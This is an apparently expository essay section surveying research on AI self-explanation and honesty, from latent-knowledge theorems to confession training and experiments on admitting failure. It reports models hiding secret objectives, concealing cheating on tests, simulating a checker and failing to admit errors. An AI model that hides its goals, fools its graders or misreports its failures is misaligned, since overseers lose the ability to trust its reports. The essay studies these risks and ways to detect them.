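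Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. Let Y be the fact in question, m the information the model has and e the information the evaluator has. In simplified notation, an honest model gives the answer y that maximises

P_model(Y = y | m),

its own best guess. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that maximises

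P(Y = y | e),

the evaluator's best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model could learn to predict. Then every model that does as well as possible in training is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training method has no preference among models that do equally well.

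The second theorem shows that perfect feedback can't guarantee honesty, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't give the probability of failure, and real training methods reach some solutions more easily than others with the same score. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that direct translation would be the natural solution, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. The theorem also covers only training that scores a model on its behaviour. A developer who could inspect how an explainer reaches its answers would have another way to choose between explainers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of feedback. However, they assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which is doubtful for a model's internals, since these may include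 things that people have no words for.

Rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes does not rule out the simulator. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers would depend on the state without describing it. A causal test of self-explanations has the same flaw if it only checks that the explanation changes when an activation changes, because the explanation could change every time and still be wrong.

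### Training on checkable questions

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed a way to make transfer more likely and to test for it. They wanted to know whether a model's statements could ever count as evidence about states such as pain or desire, but their method applies more generally to models that learn from questions with known answers and then face questions without them.

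They suggest training a model on many kinds of question about itself. Some concern its abilities, such as how accurately it answers questions on a topic or whether it wrote a given text. Others concern its internal processes, such as whether it checks for wheels when deciding if a picture shows a car. Developers would leave whole categories out of training and test the model on those. Success in an unfamiliar category would be better evidence than success on new questions of a familiar kind.

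A model could still pass by using general knowledge about models. Perez and Long therefore propose training a second copy, as a control, on questions about the outside world that resemble the first copy's questions about itself in topic and style. For example, where the first copy is asked "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", the control is asked about average accuracy in general. If the two copies answer a new question about the model differently, the difference reflects what the first copy learned from questions about itself. The developers would also remove text describing the model from its training data and limit how much it can write before answering, so that it can't study its own output.

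These precautions make a lucky guess less likely, but every held-out category still has answers that somebody can check. A model that simulates the checker could answer correctly in those categories too. Perez and Long say they are not confident that self-reports can become reliable enough for their purpose.

### Preferences implanted in GPT-4o

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a small version of this programme with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker picks the option o with the higher total

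w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅,

where w₁ is the weight on the first attribute and o₁ is how much of it the option has.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker and never showed them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

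In a second round, they trained each model on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. They also tested reports about 100 new decision-makers whose preferences they had not implanted, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these, the models relied on their own assumptions about what the character would want. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used, where 1 is a perfect match.

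| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted preferences, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. By this measure, GPT-4o's reports on implanted preferences at first accounted for 29% of the variation in its weights, and later for 55%.

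The improvement on other preferences matters more for transfer, because researchers did not train into the model most of what an auditor wants to know, but it is also harder to interpret. General knowledge about Jean Valjean could guide both the model's choices and its reports, so an outsider might predict the weights fairly well. Training might also have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly, which would improve reports on any subject. Training a second model on the same reports and asking it about the first model's choices would help separate these explanations.

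Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. They point out that fine-tuning on the choices may, as a side effect, have made the models tend to describe those choices accurately. They tested only one type of question, about weights in a choice between two options, so they showed transfer only from some choices of this kind to others.

### From one kind of explanation to another

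Li needs wider transfer, such as a model that learns to describe features and can then predict the results of activation patching. In February 2026 she listed this as an open problem. Tests of narrower transfer, to new kinds of hints, vectors and implanted behaviours, have had mixed results.

The widest generalization so far comes from work on honesty. In *Spilling the Beans*, Chloe Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gives a wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

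One test used long tasks in which the model's instructions included a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked directly afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model almost always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

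In another experiment, they used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, so that its apparent beliefs differed from the facts. Most of the transfer to secret objectives disappeared when they trained the model to call its answers true or false according to the facts, but much of it returned when they trained the model to do so according to its apparent beliefs.

This suggests that training on correct answers isn't enough if the model doesn't believe them, because it rewards the model for saying what the checker accepts, not for reporting what it believes, as training on its beliefs would. This is a problem for self-explanation, where researchers usually have a measurement but don't know what the model believes. A wrong feature label might then do more harm than one wrong answer, because it also teaches the model to defer to labels.

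The secret objectives were in the prompt, so the model had access to them and only had to disclose them. But a model may pursue an objective it acquired in training without being able to describe it. The honesty training also reduced how often the model followed the system's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, from 72% to 61%. Disclosing a secret objective meant breaking an instruction, so disobedience may explain some of the transfer, though Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that it is the main cause.

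Li's reason to expect wide transfer is that language models trained on many tasks can perform new ones by combining abilities they learned separately. A model that can reason, describe a feature and predict the effect of a patch might combine these skills to work out why it made a diagnosis, either silently or in writing. She also considers that a model might answer different kinds of questions without a separate circuit for each, by using either one coherent representation of itself or a general procedure for translating its internal operations into language.

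The comparison with ordinary language models is less encouraging than it sounds, because they learned to combine skills from a huge variety of text, while training for self-explanation has covered only a few kinds of question. Errors also accumulate when an explanation depends on several predictions. Li, Guo and colleagues' Qwen explainer predicted a patching result exactly in 64% of cases. If an explanation needed three such predictions and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 26% of the time. Written reasoning would help, since a researcher could check each step.

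Li suggests looking for a general exercise that takes few resources and could do for self-explanation what predicting text did for language. One candidate is having a model predict its own next token, which would provide unlimited correct answers and is easy for the model but hard for an outsider. But a model can do this by running its usual computation, so the exercise might never require it to describe how that computation works.

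### Confessions and unrewarded admissions

Li also hopes models could monitor themselves as they work. A model that represents its own mechanisms might notice a made-up fact or an unsafe plan and correct it before replying. Among large developers, the closest attempt is OpenAI's work on confessions, by Joglekar and colleagues (2025). According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task.

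The separation matters because, under a single reward, a model that had cheated on a programming test would lose its reward by admitting it, so training would favour concealment. With separate rewards, the model can keep its reward for the task and gain more by confessing. *Split Personality Training* reports that the method rarely missed misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but the miss rate covers only misbehaviour that somebody could establish without the confession. If the model can fool the confession's grader, training rewards it for convincing the grader, even when the confession is false.

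In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to admissions of failure when no reward depends on them. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on puzzles in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught it to report failed attempts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

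Even rounding errors could change the admission rate. When the researchers varied only how the computer divided up each batch of examples, which leaves the mathematics unchanged, the rate ranged from 19% to 85% over six runs. The average was 63% after training and 68% before, so training didn't generally suppress admissions, but it made the rate in any one run depend on chance.

Suppose a model solves 42% of its problems and never reports a failure that didn't happen. If it admits 90% of its failures, about 12% of the answers a user gets without an admission are wrong. If it admits 26%, about half of them are. The model would score 42% on an accuracy test in either case.

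When a model doesn't admit an error, Feng and colleagues also can't tell whether it failed to notice the error or noticed it without reporting it. In the main version of the task, inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Also adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong did not make them any more consistent. The admissions therefore depended heavily on a formatting cue.

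They also trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90%. When they tied the phrase to a visible marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. Clear rules seem to keep a behaviour stable, which supports rewarding confessions explicitly. But a confession has no visible marker to trigger it, so the model has to work out for itself that it has failed.

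Another remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This made admissions much more consistent across runs. It also reduced the small model's success at the puzzles, although a version with seven billion weights improved slightly. The original instability also appeared at that size and in a model with 32 billion weights, but success rates varied more there, so the contrast was less clear. None of these experiments used a model close in size to current commercial ones.

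### Deception, over-trust and human confabulation

A model might mislead people about itself to achieve a goal. Perez and Long consider this speculative but point out that self-reports would be convenient for it, since people often can't refute them. They suggest training models to be truthful in general, or relying on models that predict text and don't pursue long-term goals. The second option has become less practical because the systems that companies most want to audit are agents. *Spilling the Beans* gives some support to the first option, since honesty about school facts carried over to secrets the model had been told to keep. However, Li, Phuong and Tan admit that an instruction in a prompt may be a weaker incentive than a goal acquired in training.

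Better self-knowledge could also help a model deceive. Perez and Long worry that a model that understands its training could learn to interfere with it, though they knew of no demonstration that introspective training increases this risk. They recommend withholding tools from such a model and choosing the questions carefully. Asking whether it checks for wheels is fine, but they would not train it to answer which dangerous behaviours its training fails to discourage, even though an auditor would want to know.

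Keeping the ability separate from the working model may be better. *Split Personality Training* puts an honest persona in a LoRA adapter that is switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change how the model behaves in ordinary use. In Li, Phuong and Tan's experiments, the training did change the working model, but it didn't affect how well the model completed secret objectives or evaded a monitor, so the model's honesty under questioning helps only if someone questions it.

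Trusting models' reports too much could do harm even if no model ever deceives anyone. A doctor who has seen a model correctly explain the effect of ten hints may believe its account of an unusual diagnosis, even though the model's training never covered such questions. Its accuracy on easy questions would then make its errors on hard ones more dangerous. Developers could reduce this risk by reporting the measured accuracy for each kind of question and identifying the kinds that nobody has tested. They could also train models to answer "I don't know", which Perez and Long consider the right answer to some questions, and a hospital should be suspicious of a model that never gives that answer.

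Defenders of self-explanation can reply that people make up reasons too. Introspection researchers usually cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one of its studies, shoppers compared clothes laid out in a row and chose the rightmost item about four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen by the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered. In another, people read some words, later answered questions, and then guessed which of the words had influenced their answers. Their guesses resembled those of outside observers and were unrelated to the words' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people were applying general theories about what causes behaviour.

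Later studies found people's self-reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues cite work in which the weights people reported correlated with those guiding their choices at about 0.80, slightly above the trained GPT-4o models. Human confabulation is still a poor excuse for a model's, because a hospital would rely on one model for thousands of patients and any systematic error would affect them all. A more useful lesson from the human studies is that a plausible explanation is not evidence of introspection if observers can produce the same one without access to the person. This also applies to language models, which are trained on a great many such explanations.

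### Checks that remain

Researchers can rerun the same model with a single change as often as they like, which psychologists can't do with shoppers. To test reports on a motive that they can't measure directly, researchers could implant a known version of it, as Plunkett and colleagues did with preferences, and see whether the model reports it. They would have to check the content of the report and not just whether it changed, because a model that picks its explanation at random could pass the test otherwise. Success would show that the model can report a motive of that kind, but an implanted motive may differ from one that arose in ordinary training.

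Held-out questions are most informative when the checker used in training would get them wrong and a better check exists, because on ordinary questions honest reporting and simulating the checker give the same answers. For example, researchers could train an explainer on feature labels from an automatic labelling program and test it only on features that careful experiments show to be mislabelled. If the explainer describes those features correctly, it isn't copying the program. Li, Guo and colleagues found a hint of this when their explainer's descriptions predicted features' activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from.

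Perez and Long also recommend comparing many versions of a model that differ only in details such as the random seed. Reports that vary widely between versions deserve little trust. By that standard, a hospital should not be reassured when one of Feng and colleagues' models makes no admission. But agreement between versions is much weaker evidence than disagreement, since 20 copies trained on the same answers could all learn to simulate the same checker.

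Agreement between methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses. A self-report, an activation reader built from another copy of the model, and an experiment on the prompt could all identify the user's suggestion as the cause of a diagnosis. The experiment adds the most because its result doesn't depend on what the other two learned to output. If no experiment is possible, the hospital can still use a report to look for evidence that people can check, such as a faulty batch of training records.
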